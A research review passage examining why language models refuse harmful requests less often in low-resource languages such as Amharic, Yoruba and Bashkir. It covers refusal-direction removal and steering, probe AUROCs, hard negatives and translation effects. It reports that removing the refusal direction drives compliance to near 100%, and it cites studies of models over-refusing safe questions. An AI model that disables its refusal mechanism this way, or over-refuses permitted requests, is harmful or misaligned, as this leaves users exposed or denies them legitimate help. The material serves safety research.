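Wang and colleagues attribute the Yoruba scores to harmful requests that are "compact but poorly-separated". This resembles Language A in the worked example, where the gap between harmful and harmless requests and the spread are equally small, so the ranking is still almost perfect. If the resemblance holds, the Yoruba results for Llama and Qwen suggest miscalibrated refusal rather than weak recognition of harm.

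A low silhouette score wouldn't settle the matter either, because the score depends on distances in every dimension, including those unrelated to harm. The English scores in the worked example, with averages of 4 and 0 and a spread of 1, have a silhouette of about 0.7 when they are the only dimension. If requests also vary, with the same spread, in 50 unrelated dimensions such as topic and length, the silhouette falls to about 0.07, although the AUROC along the harmfulness direction is still 0.998. Shrinking the harmfulness scores to 40% of their size, as in Language A, lowers the silhouette further, to about 0.01, but doesn't change the AUROC. A pure calibration failure can therefore be mistaken for a collapse in separation.

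### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

PolyRefuse included only one low-resource language, Yoruba, so nobody could tell whether Yoruba was typical of such languages. Ivanova repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with three more: Belarusian (Slavic), Bashkir (Turkic) and Tajik (Iranian). She translated the prompts with Google's cloud service and checked the translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian. She is not a native speaker of Belarusian, Bashkir or Tajik, and was least confident about the Bashkir translations.

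| Qwen2.5-14B | Compliance, unmodified | English direction removed | English direction added | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 99.8% | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 99.8% | about 1% | 0.169 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 97.7% | about 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 99.1% | about 43% | 0.065 |

Removing the English direction raised compliance by 75 percentage points in Belarusian but by only 10 in Bashkir and 7 in Tajik. These raw increases are misleading, because a model that already complies with 92% of requests can't go up by more than 8 points. To correct for this ceiling, Ivanova divided each increase by the largest one possible. With *c*₀ for compliance before the removal and *c*₁ for compliance after it,

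Δ = (*c*₁ − *c*₀) / (1 − *c*₀)

For Bashkir, this gives (0.977 − 0.879) / (1 − 0.879) = 0.81. The result is 0.89 for Tajik and almost exactly 1 for Belarusian. The English direction therefore controls most of Qwen's few refusals in Bashkir and Tajik, much as it does for Gemma in Yoruba.

Ivanova also extracted directions from the three new languages and removed each of them in all four. The table gives the corrected effects.

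| Direction taken from | Effect in English | Effect in Belarusian | Effect in Bashkir | Effect in Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The Belarusian direction affects refusal nearly as much as the English one, except in Bashkir. The Bashkir and Tajik directions have little effect in most languages, even their own. Ivanova concludes that these two don't reliably affect refusal in any language she tested. That is too strong for the Tajik direction in Belarusian, where removing it raised compliance from 24.7% to 71.9%, almost two thirds of the possible increase.

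The correction magnifies small differences where compliance has little room to rise. One percentage point of compliance changes Δ by about 0.01 in English, 0.08 in Bashkir and 0.13 in Tajik. The large negative Δ of −1.30 comes from a fall in compliance from 87.9% to 72.2%. Ivanova's 95% confidence interval for compliance in Bashkir without the Belarusian direction runs from 86.9% to 92.1%. Δ could therefore be between −0.08 and 0.35, even before allowing for uncertainty in the baseline, so the Δ of 0.13 in the table may reflect no effect.

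Ivanova infers that universality is a matter of degree and depends on how well the model is aligned in the source language. This fits her results, but a useless Bashkir direction doesn't mean that refusals in Bashkir have a separate mechanism. The extraction method compares the average for harmful requests, which the model tends to refuse, with the average for harmless ones. Where the model refuses almost nothing, the difference between these averages can't contain much information about refusal and mostly reflects other things. Wang and colleagues saw something similar in Yoruba. Directions taken from Yoruba generally transferred poorly, but they transferred somewhat better on Gemma, the model that refuses most often in that language.

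Adding the English refusal direction more than halved compliance in both Bashkir and Tajik, so it can trigger refusals in those languages when the signal is strong enough. The model still complied with four in ten requests. As with Gemma in Yoruba, a failure to recognise harm doesn't explain the remaining compliance, because adding the direction should make the model refuse even harmless requests.

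Ivanova's silhouette scores support weak separation more strongly than Wang and colleagues' scores do. Ivanova measured 0.085 for Yoruba, where this model complies with 61.5% of harmful requests. Across the five languages, lower scores go with higher compliance, except that Bashkir and Tajik, at the bottom of the ranking, are in reverse order. Yet Wang and colleagues measured 0.29 for Yoruba on the 7-billion-parameter model from the same Qwen2.5 family. Either the two models represent Yoruba very differently, or the score is sensitive to the layer and token position used to measure it.

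Ivanova's results suggest that the layer matters. She computed the silhouette scores at layer 30, where she had extracted the English direction. At that layer, the Bashkir direction is almost perpendicular to the English one (cosine similarity of about −0.01). Alignment with English peaks at roughly layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and 20 to 25 for Tajik. Some of this shift may be chance, since a search over dozens of layers and five token positions will always turn up a best match. If the shift is real, the layer 30 scores understate how well the model separates harmful from harmless requests in these languages. A Bashkir signal that forms only at layer 35 might also arrive too late to trigger refusal in the usual way, which would be a failure of routing rather than representation.

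### How parallel are the directions?

Other experiments on the geometry got different results. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, 2026) compared the English refusal direction with the difference between harmful and safe requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They used Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5 models, and native speakers corrected the translations. At layer 16, the cosine similarity with English was between −0.15 and 0.15 for every combination of language and model except Swahili on Llama, where it was 0.46.

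Oppong and colleagues also measured how much of the English gap between harmful and safe requests remains in other languages along the English refusal direction. Swahili on Llama kept 27% of the gap. Every other combination of language and model kept less than 10%, and several had negative values, meaning that harmful requests scored lower on average than safe ones. A uniform downward shift, as in Language C of the worked example, would preserve the whole gap, so it can't explain these results. But the researchers compared all the languages at the same layer, and Ivanova's results suggest that this could miss a signal at another layer.

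In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major Indian languages. In the middle of the network, the harmfulness directions for Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam were nearly parallel to the English one, with a cosine similarity of about 0.90. However, the signal was only about two thirds as strong in the Indian languages, where the gap between the harmful and harmless averages was 22 to 25, compared with 37 in English.

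Kompella and Mahajan then added the harmfulness direction at every step of the response. The model refused 65% of the harmful requests that it had previously answered in the Indian languages, but only 4% of the harmless ones. A random direction of the same size produced refusals for about 13% of the harmful requests. Because the harmless requests were close counterparts of the harmful ones, this is a stronger test than adding a direction to harmful requests alone. The same change moved mostly harmful requests over the refusal threshold, so they must have started closer to it, as a calibration failure predicts. But Sarvam's developers trained the model with these languages in mind, so the result may not carry over to Bashkir in Qwen or Twi in Llama.

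## Can harmfulness still be read from the model when it does not refuse?

Aziz and colleagues measured how much of a harm signal a model produces by itself when it processes a harmful request in Amharic or Khmer. Steering experiments don't show this, because researchers supply the signal. The team tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the three models whose refusals they had counted in 23 languages.

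### One direction for 13 other languages

Aziz and colleagues built a harmfulness direction from only the ten high-resource languages. Each language has 260 harmful and 200 harmless training requests, separate from the test requests. They pooled the activations from all ten languages and took the difference between the harmful and the harmless average. Pooling should partly cancel out the quirks of a single language, such as typical English phrasing. They then chose the layer where removing the direction reduced refusal most, which was layer 15 in Qwen, layer 20 in Gemma and layer 10 in Llama. These layers are about halfway through Qwen and Gemma and a third of the way through Llama.

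Next, they projected requests in the seven medium-resource and six low-resource languages onto this direction. None of these languages had contributed to the direction, so this tests whether it transfers to them. The AUROC was above 0.85 for most model-language pairs, including some in which the model seldom refuses. The lowest refusal rates for harmful requests in the study were 4.4% (Qwen in Amharic), 9.8% (Llama in Amharic), 20.8% (Llama in Yoruba) and 22.9% (Qwen in Swahili).

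Balani and Panda reproduced the basic result on Qwen with a probe trained only on English. When the harmless requests were everyday instructions, as in the original experiment, the AUROC was 0.991 in Swahili and 0.977 in Amharic. (They argue that such requests make the test too easy.)

An AUROC of 0.85 is well above guessing, but closer to Language B's 0.76 in the worked example than to the 0.998 for English. If scores are normally distributed with equal spreads, an AUROC of 0.85 means the average scores for harmful and harmless requests are about 1.5 standard deviations apart. The best threshold would then catch 77% of harmful requests and wrongly flag 23% of harmless ones. A stricter threshold that flagged only 2% of harmless requests, which is Gemma's rate in English, would catch just 28% of harmful ones. A refusal rate that low could therefore come from weak separation between harmful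 and harmless requests, even with a sensible threshold.

English classifiers have the same problem. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) tested ShieldGemma, a 9-billion-parameter guard model. Its AUROC was 0.94, but it caught only 30% of harmful requests at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless ones.

Still, activations in the middle of Qwen's network contain much more information about whether an Amharic request is harmful than its refusals do. Balani and Panda measured an AUROC of 0.977 for these activations. If we again assume that scores are normally distributed, a threshold that flagged 5.4% of harmless requests, the same share that Qwen refuses, would catch about 89% of harmful ones. Qwen refuses only 4.4% of the harmful requests.

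By the same arithmetic, a high threshold alone is also unlikely to explain why Qwen refuses so few harmful requests in Amharic. Suppose Qwen refused every request for which this score was above a threshold. If the threshold were so high that Qwen refused only 4.4% of harmful requests, it would refuse almost no harmless ones, yet it refuses 5.4% of them. Those refusals may be unrelated to harm, for instance if the judge mistook confused replies for refusals. If they are related to harm, Qwen's refusals in Amharic must depend on something other than this score.

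### Lower scores and larger doses

The AUROC measures how well the scores rank requests, not how high the scores are. When Aziz and colleagues plotted the scores by resource tier, harmful requests scored lower in lower-resource languages in all three models, and fewer of them reached the range in which requests in high-resource languages usually trigger a refusal. These lower scores, together with the high AUROC, are their main evidence that the signal exists but is too weak.

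A drop in the scores of harmful requests is consistent with any of the explanations. In the worked example, these scores are lower than in English in all three low-resource languages, but only Language B is a representation failure. Distinguishing the explanations also requires measuring how far the scores of harmless requests fall and how much the scores spread out.

Oppong and colleagues found that most of the gap between the average scores of harmful and safe requests disappeared in the four African languages they tested. A small gap can still go with a high AUROC if the spread of scores shrinks too, as in Language A. But a smaller spread can't explain why, in some cases, harmful requests scored below safe ones on average. That may have happened because the study used a direction taken from English alone and the same layer in every model, or because of which safe requests it used.

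In a second experiment, Aziz and colleagues added the direction to the activations, scaled by increasing values of λ, and recorded how often the models refused harmful requests. Refusals rose to a peak, and lower-resource languages needed a larger λ to reach it. We would expect this if harmful requests in those languages start further below the threshold.

The larger dose may also be needed because the direction has less effect on the output in those languages. In addition, the position of the peak depends on the dose at which the text starts to become garbled, because the judge was told to count garbled replies as non-refusals. If the text in one language becomes garbled only at a higher dose, the peak could occur at a higher dose for that reason alone.

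The more serious gap is the effect on harmless requests. Suppose we raise every score in the worked example until the model refuses 97.7% of harmful requests, as it does in English. This takes a dose of 1.2 in Language A and 3 in both B and C. The model then refuses 2.3% of harmless requests in A and C, but 84.1% in B. All three languages need a larger dose than English, and only the refusal rate on harmless requests shows that B has the representation failure. The dose curves for harmful requests therefore can't rule out such a failure.

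A dose experiment also needs a control with a random direction of the same size, because any large push could disrupt a model enough to change its answers. Aziz and colleagues report no such control for adding or removing the direction. Kompella and Mahajan ran both checks on Sarvam-30B, and their results are good evidence of a weak but usable signal in that model's Indian languages, but nobody has shown the same for Qwen in Amharic.

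### Setting a new threshold

If the direction is right and only the threshold is wrong, a few labelled examples in the target language should be enough to correct it. Aziz and colleagues tested this with a classifier that labels a request harmful if its score exceeds a threshold *t*. They first used the threshold that worked for high-resource languages, then reset it using a few harmful and harmless requests in the target language.

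One or two examples of each kind were often enough to improve classification. The high-resource direction worked better than a direction estimated from the same few examples. The researchers included a random direction as a control, so the gain doesn't come merely from fitting a threshold in the right language.

It makes sense that so few examples can help when the direction is already known, because they only have to set the threshold. One pair of examples would be a poor way to find the direction itself, since an activation in Qwen is a list of 3,584 numbers and the difference between one harmful and one harmless activation mostly reflects the topics of the two requests. In Language A, a threshold midway between the scores of one random harmful and one random harmless request catches 94.9% of harmful requests on average and wrongly flags 5.1% of harmless ones. The English threshold caught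 15.9% of harmful requests.

But the same procedure also raises the catch rate in Language B, from 15.9% to 65.8%, while wrongly flagging 34.2% of harmless requests. Average accuracy across harmful and harmless requests rises from 57% to 66%. An improvement in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of a calibration failure. The evidence is stronger if accuracy returns almost to its level in high-resource languages.

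Aziz and colleagues also tested classifiers that use several directions at once, again learned from high-resource languages. They scored each classifier by F1, which combines the share of harmful requests it flags with the share of its flags that are correct. The table shows F1 averaged over the low-resource languages and over different numbers of labelled examples, from 0 to 64 of each kind.

| Average F1 in low-resource languages | One direction | Ten directions |
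|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.866 | 0.895 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.781 | 0.815 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.680 | 0.720 |

Using ten directions instead of one raises the score by only 0.03 to 0.04, so a single direction already contains most of the information this kind of classifier can use. The differences between models are larger, and Llama's scores are poor. For comparison, a classifier that called every test request harmful would score about 0.70 if F1 is calculated for the harmful class, because slightly more than half of the test requests are harmful.

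Some of Llama's trouble comes from the threshold, since F1, unlike AUROC, depends on where the threshold lies. In Qwen and Gemma, the choice of low-resource language for the labelled examples made little difference. In Llama, the average classification score was 0.804 with examples from the language being tested and 0.628 with examples from another low-resource language. Qwen and Gemma seem to need a similar correction in all six languages, while Llama seems to need a different one for each. Layer 10 may also be too early. Ivanova's results for Bashkir suggest that the signal can line up with the English direction at later layers in some languages than in others, so a direction taken a third of the way through the network might miss it.

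### From "readable" to "used"

Aziz and colleagues narrowed their claim between versions of their paper. In the first version, from May 2026, they concluded that calibration, not representation, fails to transfer to low-resource languages. In the abstract of the October version, they say only that "complete absence of harmfulness information cannot explain many failures". The October title still describes the failures as "Action Failures, Not Representation Failures".

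The October wording is a much weaker claim than the May wording. It can be true even if the representation has partly decayed, and the experiments support it well. Any AUROC reliably above 0.5 rules out a complete absence of information, so even Language B's result is enough. The May wording is true only if the representation is good enough for refusal and the model has a working way of using it. A high AUROC can't establish the second condition, because the researchers read the activations using a direction and labels that they chose, and the model may never use its activations that way.

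A language model can contain information that it doesn't use in its answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a task with competing variables in which a model often gives the wrong value. When the model was wrong, a probe on its final layer still recovered the right value 74% of the time, 37 times the rate expected from guessing.

Harm can be readable even in models that have no tendency to refuse. Llorente-Saguer compared 12 small models (0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters) on English requests. They included base models, safety-trained models, and versions of the safety-trained models from which other people had removed the refusal direction. Harmful requests were almost equally easy to detect in all three groups. Removing refusal changed the AUROC by at most 0.003, and the AUROC for the best-performing direction varied by at most 0.013 within a model family.

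This result partly supports Aziz and colleagues, since it confirms that a model can lose the ability to refuse and keep the information about harm. But a base model has never learned to refuse, so it has no refusal mechanism that "fails to act". The same might be true of a chat model in Amharic. Pre-training could make harm readable in the language without safety training ever having connected it to refusal. In that case, lowering the refusal threshold might not help.

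A high AUROC also doesn't identify a unique internal signal. Llorente-Saguer extracted two harm directions from the same layer, one from the largest values across all tokens of the request and the other from the last token of the prompt. Both separated harmful from harmless requests well, but they were 73° apart, so at most one can exactly match what the model uses to decide whether to refuse.

Aziz and colleagues can answer part of this objection. They chose the layer by its effect on refusal, and adding the direction makes models refuse more in low-resource languages, so the direction has a causal effect and isn't just a readout. However, a direction as a whole can affect refusal even if the part that separates the requests in a given language has no effect.

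Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a gap of this kind in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They studied the same model and layer as Aziz and colleagues (Gemma-2-9B, layer 20), but with a probe for whether statements are true. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns thousands of components, called features, and is trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few of them. Then they ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe, and again by how strongly the model's true-or-false answer depends on them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

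Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed between 13% and 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. In repeats on resampled data, the difference between the first two groups was smaller, at 10.5% against 5.9%. The experiment shows that much of a direction's reading can come from features with little effect on behaviour, even when the direction itself is known to affect behaviour. It concerns truth in English, so it doesn't show that the harmfulness direction has the same problem in Amharic.

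A two-dimensional example shows how this could produce all of the results so far. Suppose an activation has two components, *x* and *y*, each with a spread of 1, and that the model refuses when *x* is above 2. The value of *y* has no effect on refusal. Harmless requests average (0, 0) in every language. In high-resource languages, harmful requests average (3.2, 2.4), so the model refuses 88.5% of them. The harmfulness direction, scaled to length one, is

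*v* = (0.8, 0.6)

and harmful requests score 4 on it, on average. Now take a Language D in which harmful requests average (0, 4). They differ from harmless ones only in *y*, so the model refuses 2.3% of each. On the harmfulness direction, though, they average 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, and the AUROC is 0.955.

Language D passes every test in the previous sections. A direction taken from other languages separates harmful from harmless requests well, harmful requests score lower than in English, and a new threshold on the score makes a good classifier. Removing *v* stops refusals in high-resource languages. Adding λ*v* raises *x* by 0.8λ, so a large enough λ causes refusals in Language D as well. Yet the model has a routing failure, because none of its own information about harm in Language D reaches the component that controls refusal. Lowering the model's threshold would make it refuse equal numbers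 of harmful and harmless requests.

Refusal rates indicate that this worry is most serious for Qwen in Amharic, where there is no sign that information about harm affects refusals. Gemma refuses almost as selectively in Swahili as in English, so this information must be affecting its refusals.

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of cause-and-effect questions, proposes a stricter standard for claiming that a model encodes an answer. A probe must recover the answer, its output must flip when a minimal change to the question reverses the correct answer, and sham and random directions must do no better than chance. Aziz and colleagues' result meets the first condition in most languages, and their random-direction control partly meets the third. They didn't test the second condition with minimal changes that turn a harmful request into a harmless one.

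Aziz and colleagues' classifiers seem to respond partly to alarming words. The researchers kept the classifiers fixed and tested them on harmful requests from IndoSafety, a benchmark in Indonesian and related languages that native speakers adapted to local culture. The classifiers detected direct requests for help with malicious acts more easily. Most errors involved privacy leaks, misleading information and excessive reliance on chatbots, where the researchers note that requests are worded less directly than those about weapons or crimes.

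A model might also recognise a few familiar words without understanding the request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tests comprehension directly by having models summarise in English the goal of a harmful request and label its intent. Four models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters recovered 99.2% of the goals when the request was in English, but between 10.0% and 48.4% when it was in one of four lower-resource languages. The other models in the study recovered between 60.1% and 94.7% in those same languages.

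Aziz and colleagues' models fall within the size range of the weaker group. If they understand low-resource requests about as poorly as that group, then in many cases the classifier detects that a request is about something dangerous, but the model couldn't state what the request is for. "Recognises the harm but fails to act" would overstate the model's understanding in those cases. However, low summary scores may understate comprehension, because a summary also tests whether the model can write down what it has understood.

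A low AUROC in Llama also does not prove that harm plays no part in its refusals. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. Probes recovered little about the count from certain activations in the middle of the network, yet swapping those activations changed the models' answers.

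## Does that reading hold up against harmless requests that look harmful?

The high AUROCs for Amharic and Swahili come from tests with easy negatives. When Balani and Panda used harmless requests worded like harmful ones (hard negatives), most of the separation in low-resource languages disappeared.

### What a probe can read besides harm

Balani and Panda, like Aziz and colleagues, drew their easy test largely from AdvBench and Alpaca, which differ in trivial ways. Llorente-Saguer found that every AdvBench request ends in a full stop and almost no Alpaca instruction does. A classifier that used only the final punctuation mark had an AUROC above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before fitting any probes. Balani and Panda report that length alone gave an AUROC of 0.688 on their easy test, but they don't describe a check on punctuation. If they left the full stops in and the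 translations kept them, punctuation could produce a near-perfect score in any language.

Differences in vocabulary between harmful and harmless requests are harder to remove. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, trained two classifiers on the text of English requests, one using words and the other using short strings of characters. Neither used a model's activations, yet their AUROCs were 0.976 and 0.987 when the harmful and harmless requests came from separate collections. On 70 pairs of harmful and harmless requests about the same topics, the AUROCs were only about 0.54 and 0.57.

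A probe might also respond to a dangerous-sounding topic rather than to what the person wants to do. Suppose that a dangerous topic adds 3 to a request's score and a harmful aim adds another 4, with a standard deviation of 1. Harmful requests then average 7, everyday requests (the easy negatives) average 0, and harmless requests about dangerous topics (the hard negatives) average 3. The AUROC is almost exactly 1 with easy negatives and 0.998 with hard ones. Suppose that in Language E the topic still adds 3 but a harmful aim adds only 0.2, a loss of 95% of the signal about aims. The AUROC falls to 0.556 with hard negatives but only to 0.988 with easy ones.

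### Hard negatives in English

In the first version of Schwarz's paper, from July 2026, a probe separated harmful from harmless requests much less well when the two were closely matched. Schwarz built 163 pairs, each with a disguised harmful request and a harmless one that had the same topic and form but a different intended outcome. The probe was a difference between averages, like the harmfulness direction. Schwarz fitted it on AdvBench and separately collected harmless requests. Its AUROC was between 0.996 and 0.999 on new requests from those sources, but on the pairs it was 0.590 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.605 for Mistral 7B and 0.690 for Qwen2.5 7B.

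The probe still scored the harmful request above its harmless twin in 66% of the pairs for Llama, 72% for Mistral and 85% for Qwen. The AUROC is lower because it also compares requests from different pairs, and a harmless question about explosives may well score above a harmful one about tax fraud. No single threshold works well for such scores, since one low enough to catch 95% of the harmful requests would also have flagged between 79% and 92% of the harmless twins.

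Some of the drop occurs because the harmful requests are disguised, which makes them harder to recognise. In the first 43 pairs, the guard model Llama Guard 3 flagged about 65% of the harmful requests, compared with about 98% for AdvBench. When Schwarz kept only the pairs that Llama Guard 3 classified correctly, the probe's AUROC rose to between 0.656 and 0.819.

A low score from one probe also doesn't prove that the activations lack the information. For a later version of the paper, Schwarz fitted a more elaborate probe on about 3,000 requests from 43 categories. On the 70 pairs that the text classifiers had failed on, its AUROC was between 0.945 and 0.974. Several things changed at once, so we can't tell which helped, but the activations clearly contained information that the simpler probe had missed.

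XSTest, the test set that Balani and Panda used, is less extreme. To find models that refuse too much, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions for it that use the vocabulary of unsafe ones, such as questions about killing a Python process (a running program). They minimally edited these to produce 200 unsafe counterparts, such as questions about killing a person. Llama 2 70B with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe questions, which Röttger and colleagues attributed to oversensitivity to particular words.

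Probes can do well on these questions. Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction on AdvBench and Alpaca and used it to separate three collections of harmful requests from XSTest's safe questions. Averaged over 12 models, the AUROCs were between 0.975 and 0.998, slightly higher than against Alpaca (0.961 to 0.992). The collapse on hard negatives that Balani and Panda cite from this study was that of the guard model ShieldGemma, not the probe. With XSTest as the source of harmless requests and a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of them, ShieldGemma caught between 14.5% and 30.5% of harmful requests. Sentence form may have helped the probe, since XSTest consists of questions and AdvBench of instructions.

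That difference disappears when both the harmful and the harmless requests come from XSTest. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931 there for probes on four base models, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier. The probes therefore use more than the wording, although the text-only score shows that some verbal cues remain in XSTest. On OR-Bench, another set of harmless requests that sound harmful, the same probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of the requests as harmful at their default threshold.

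### The test in nine other languages

Balani and Panda compared an easy test (AdvBench against Alpaca) with a hard one (the unsafe half of XSTest against the safe half). Each test had 200 harmful and 250 harmless requests, which they translated into nine languages with a small version of Meta's translation model NLLB-200. For both Qwen2.5-7B and Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B, they trained a separate probe for each test on English activations, chose the layer where it worked best in English, and applied it unchanged to the other languages. They grouped the languages into tiers by the resources available for training NLLB-200, so the tiers differ somewhat from those based on Common Crawl.

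| Language | Tier | Qwen2.5-7B AUROC, easy → hard | Aya Expanse 8B AUROC, easy → hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | source | 1.000 → 0.997 | 1.000 → 0.998 |
| French | high | 1.000 → 0.993 | 0.989 → 0.995 |
| Spanish | high | 1.000 → 0.990 | 0.999 → 0.992 |
| Mandarin | high | 0.999 → 0.964 | 0.997 → 0.974 |
| Vietnamese | medium | 1.000 → 0.981 | 1.000 → 0.990 |
| Arabic | medium | 1.000 → 0.961 | 0.994 → 0.965 |
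| Hindi | medium | 1.000 → 0.931 | 0.999 → 0.980 |
| Telugu | low | 0.998 → 0.791 | 0.977 → 0.804 |
| Swahili | low | 0.991 → 0.786 | 0.983 → 0.767 |
| Amharic | low | 0.977 → 0.561 | 0.912 → 0.547 |

On Qwen, the average loss in AUROC was 0.017 in the high-resource languages, 0.042 in the medium-resource ones and 0.276 in the low-resource ones. On Aya, the losses were 0.008, 0.019 and 0.251.

Swahili and Telugu are close to the 0.76 of Language B in the worked example. If scores are normally distributed with equal spreads, the best threshold for Swahili on Qwen would catch about 71% of the harmful requests and wrongly flag 29% of the harmless ones. For Amharic, it would catch 54% and wrongly flag 46%, which is barely better than chance. The 95% confidence interval for Amharic (0.496 to 0.601) includes 0.5, so this probe may not be separating the requests at all.

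Balani and Panda wrongly describe XSTest's 200 contrast prompts as safe requests written to resemble unsafe ones, yet use them as the harmful group. According to Röttger and colleagues, the contrast prompts are unsafe and the other 250 prompts are safe. If Balani and Panda's description were right, their probe would have been separating harmless requests from other harmless requests. The group sizes match XSTest's actual split, so the mistake is probably in the wording, not the data.

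### Translation quality and tokenizers

Bad translations could produce the same pattern, since machine translation is usually worse in low-resource languages. To check this, Balani and Panda translated the hard requests back into English and compared them with the originals using chrF, which measures overlap in short strings of characters on a scale of 0 to 100. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all scored about 68, but Qwen's AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Swahili and Mandarin also had similar chrF scores (61.9 and 62.4) but very different losses in AUROC (0.204 and 0.035). Translation quality, as chrF measures it, can't explain the whole pattern.

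Across the nine languages, the correlation between tier and loss after controlling for chrF is 0.695 on Qwen and 0.709 on Aya. The published p-values, 0.038 and 0.032, do not account for the degree of freedom used by the control. Corrected, they are about 0.056 and 0.049, just either side of the usual 0.05 cut-off.

A bigger problem is that chrF is insensitive to the errors that matter most here. Whether an XSTest question is safe often depends on one word, and mistranslating that word hardly changes the character overlap that chrF measures. Translating back can even hide the mistake. If the translator renders "kill" in "kill a Python process" with a verb that applies only to living things, the back-translation will probably still contain "kill", and chrF will be high. *When Opposite Premises Translate Identically* (2026) examines an extreme version of this problem, in which commonsense questions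 with opposite English premises become the same sentence in another language. Ambiguous words are a known weakness of machine translation. *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which conventional translation systems failed on 40% to 50% of sentences with highly ambiguous words.

Lost double meanings can't account for all of the collapse, however. Only two of XSTest's ten types of safe question, homonyms and figures of speech, depend directly on double meanings, and they make up 50 of the 250 questions. If translation made these 50 indistinguishable from harmful requests and a probe separated the rest perfectly, the AUROC would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. Even if the probe scored all 50 as more harmful than every harmful request, the AUROC would be 0.80, still far above the 0.561 for Amharic. But mistranslation could affect other types too.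 A question about killing weeds is safe only because of its object, so a single mistranslated noun could make it harmful.

The similar results on Aya don't settle this, because both models read the same translations. Checking the questions with native speakers would.

Balani and Panda also considered the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Its fertility is the average number of tokens it produces per word of the English original. On Qwen, fertility is 1.07 for Mandarin, 5.16 for Amharic and 8.19 for Telugu. A model has to combine the fragments of a heavily split word to represent its meaning, which may weaken the harm signal by the end of the prompt. The correlation between fertility and the loss in AUROC is 0.59 on Qwen and 0.72 on Aya.

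When Balani and Panda controlled for fertility as well as chrF, the correlation between tier and loss fell to 0.28 on Qwen and 0.42 on Aya, and neither is statistically significant. Fertility isn't significant either after controlling for tier and chrF. Nine languages are too few to separate the effects of tier and fertility, and Hindi fits the fertility explanation badly. Qwen splits Hindi slightly more than Amharic (5.34 tokens per word), but the loss in Hindi was only 0.069.

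This weakens the claim that a shortage of training text causes the loss independently of tokenization. But it doesn't support the calibration account, because if a model fails to recognise harm in Telugu partly because its tokenizer splits words into many pieces, that is still a representation failure.

### A new probe, read at a different layer

Balani and Panda's two tests differ in more than how surface form relates to meaning, although they say that is the only difference. The harmful requests come from XSTest in the hard test and from AdvBench in the other. They also trained a new probe for the hard test, and it reads a much later layer: 23 instead of 13 in Qwen (of 28), and 20 instead of 3 in Aya (of 32). They found that this second probe, trained to make a finer distinction in English, transfers badly to low-resource languages. They therefore didn't test whether a direction like the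 one Aziz and colleagues used stops working in Amharic when the harmless requests look harmful.

They trained no in-language probes, so the cause of the bad transfer is unknown. The finer distinction may be missing in Amharic, may lie along a different direction from the English one, or may form at a different layer, which Ivanova's results for Bashkir and Tajik suggest can happen. Only a missing distinction fits their conclusion that the harmfulness representation itself degrades.

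Another concern is that Balani and Panda's probe may detect the decision to refuse, although they say it targets harmfulness. They took activations from the last token of the prompt after adding the markers that open the model's reply, and Zhao and colleagues found that activations at that position cluster by refusal instead of harm.

The hard probe may therefore be detecting that the model is about to refuse. In English, that signal would separate XSTest's unsafe questions from its safe ones very well. In Amharic, where Qwen rarely refuses anything, the signal would be missing even if the model had recognized the harm. This might also help explain why the English AUROC of 0.997 is so far above the 0.878 to 0.931 for base models, which have never learned to refuse, although the two studies differ in other ways.

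Balani and Panda didn't measure refusal, so they couldn't examine this by comparing which XSTest questions the models refused in each language. The best behavioural evidence on matched requests comes from *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, which measured how often eight models agreed to make a tool call (a command to an outside program).

| Language | Calls made, harmful requests | Calls made, benign requests | Selectivity (points) |
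|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.7% | 97.2% | 35.5 |
| Chinese | 68.1% | 96.0% | 28.0 |
| Hindi | 83.1% | 96.2% | 13.1 |
| Igbo | 92.2% | 93.7% | 1.4 |

If we count every call the model didn't make as a refusal, the sensitivity *d′* falls from about 1.6 in English to 0.8 in Hindi and 0.1 in Igbo. So a high threshold can't be the whole problem on matched requests, and either representation or routing is probably failing too. In Hindi, the failure may be in routing, because Balani and Panda's hard probe still had an AUROC of at least 0.931. But the two studies used different models and requests.

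### What is left of the calibration account

The hard test removes one argument for miscalibrated refusal. A high AUROC against everyday instructions doesn't show that a model represents harm in Amharic as well as it does in English. The English results from Schwarz and the text classifiers are enough to establish this, even without Balani and Panda's experiment.

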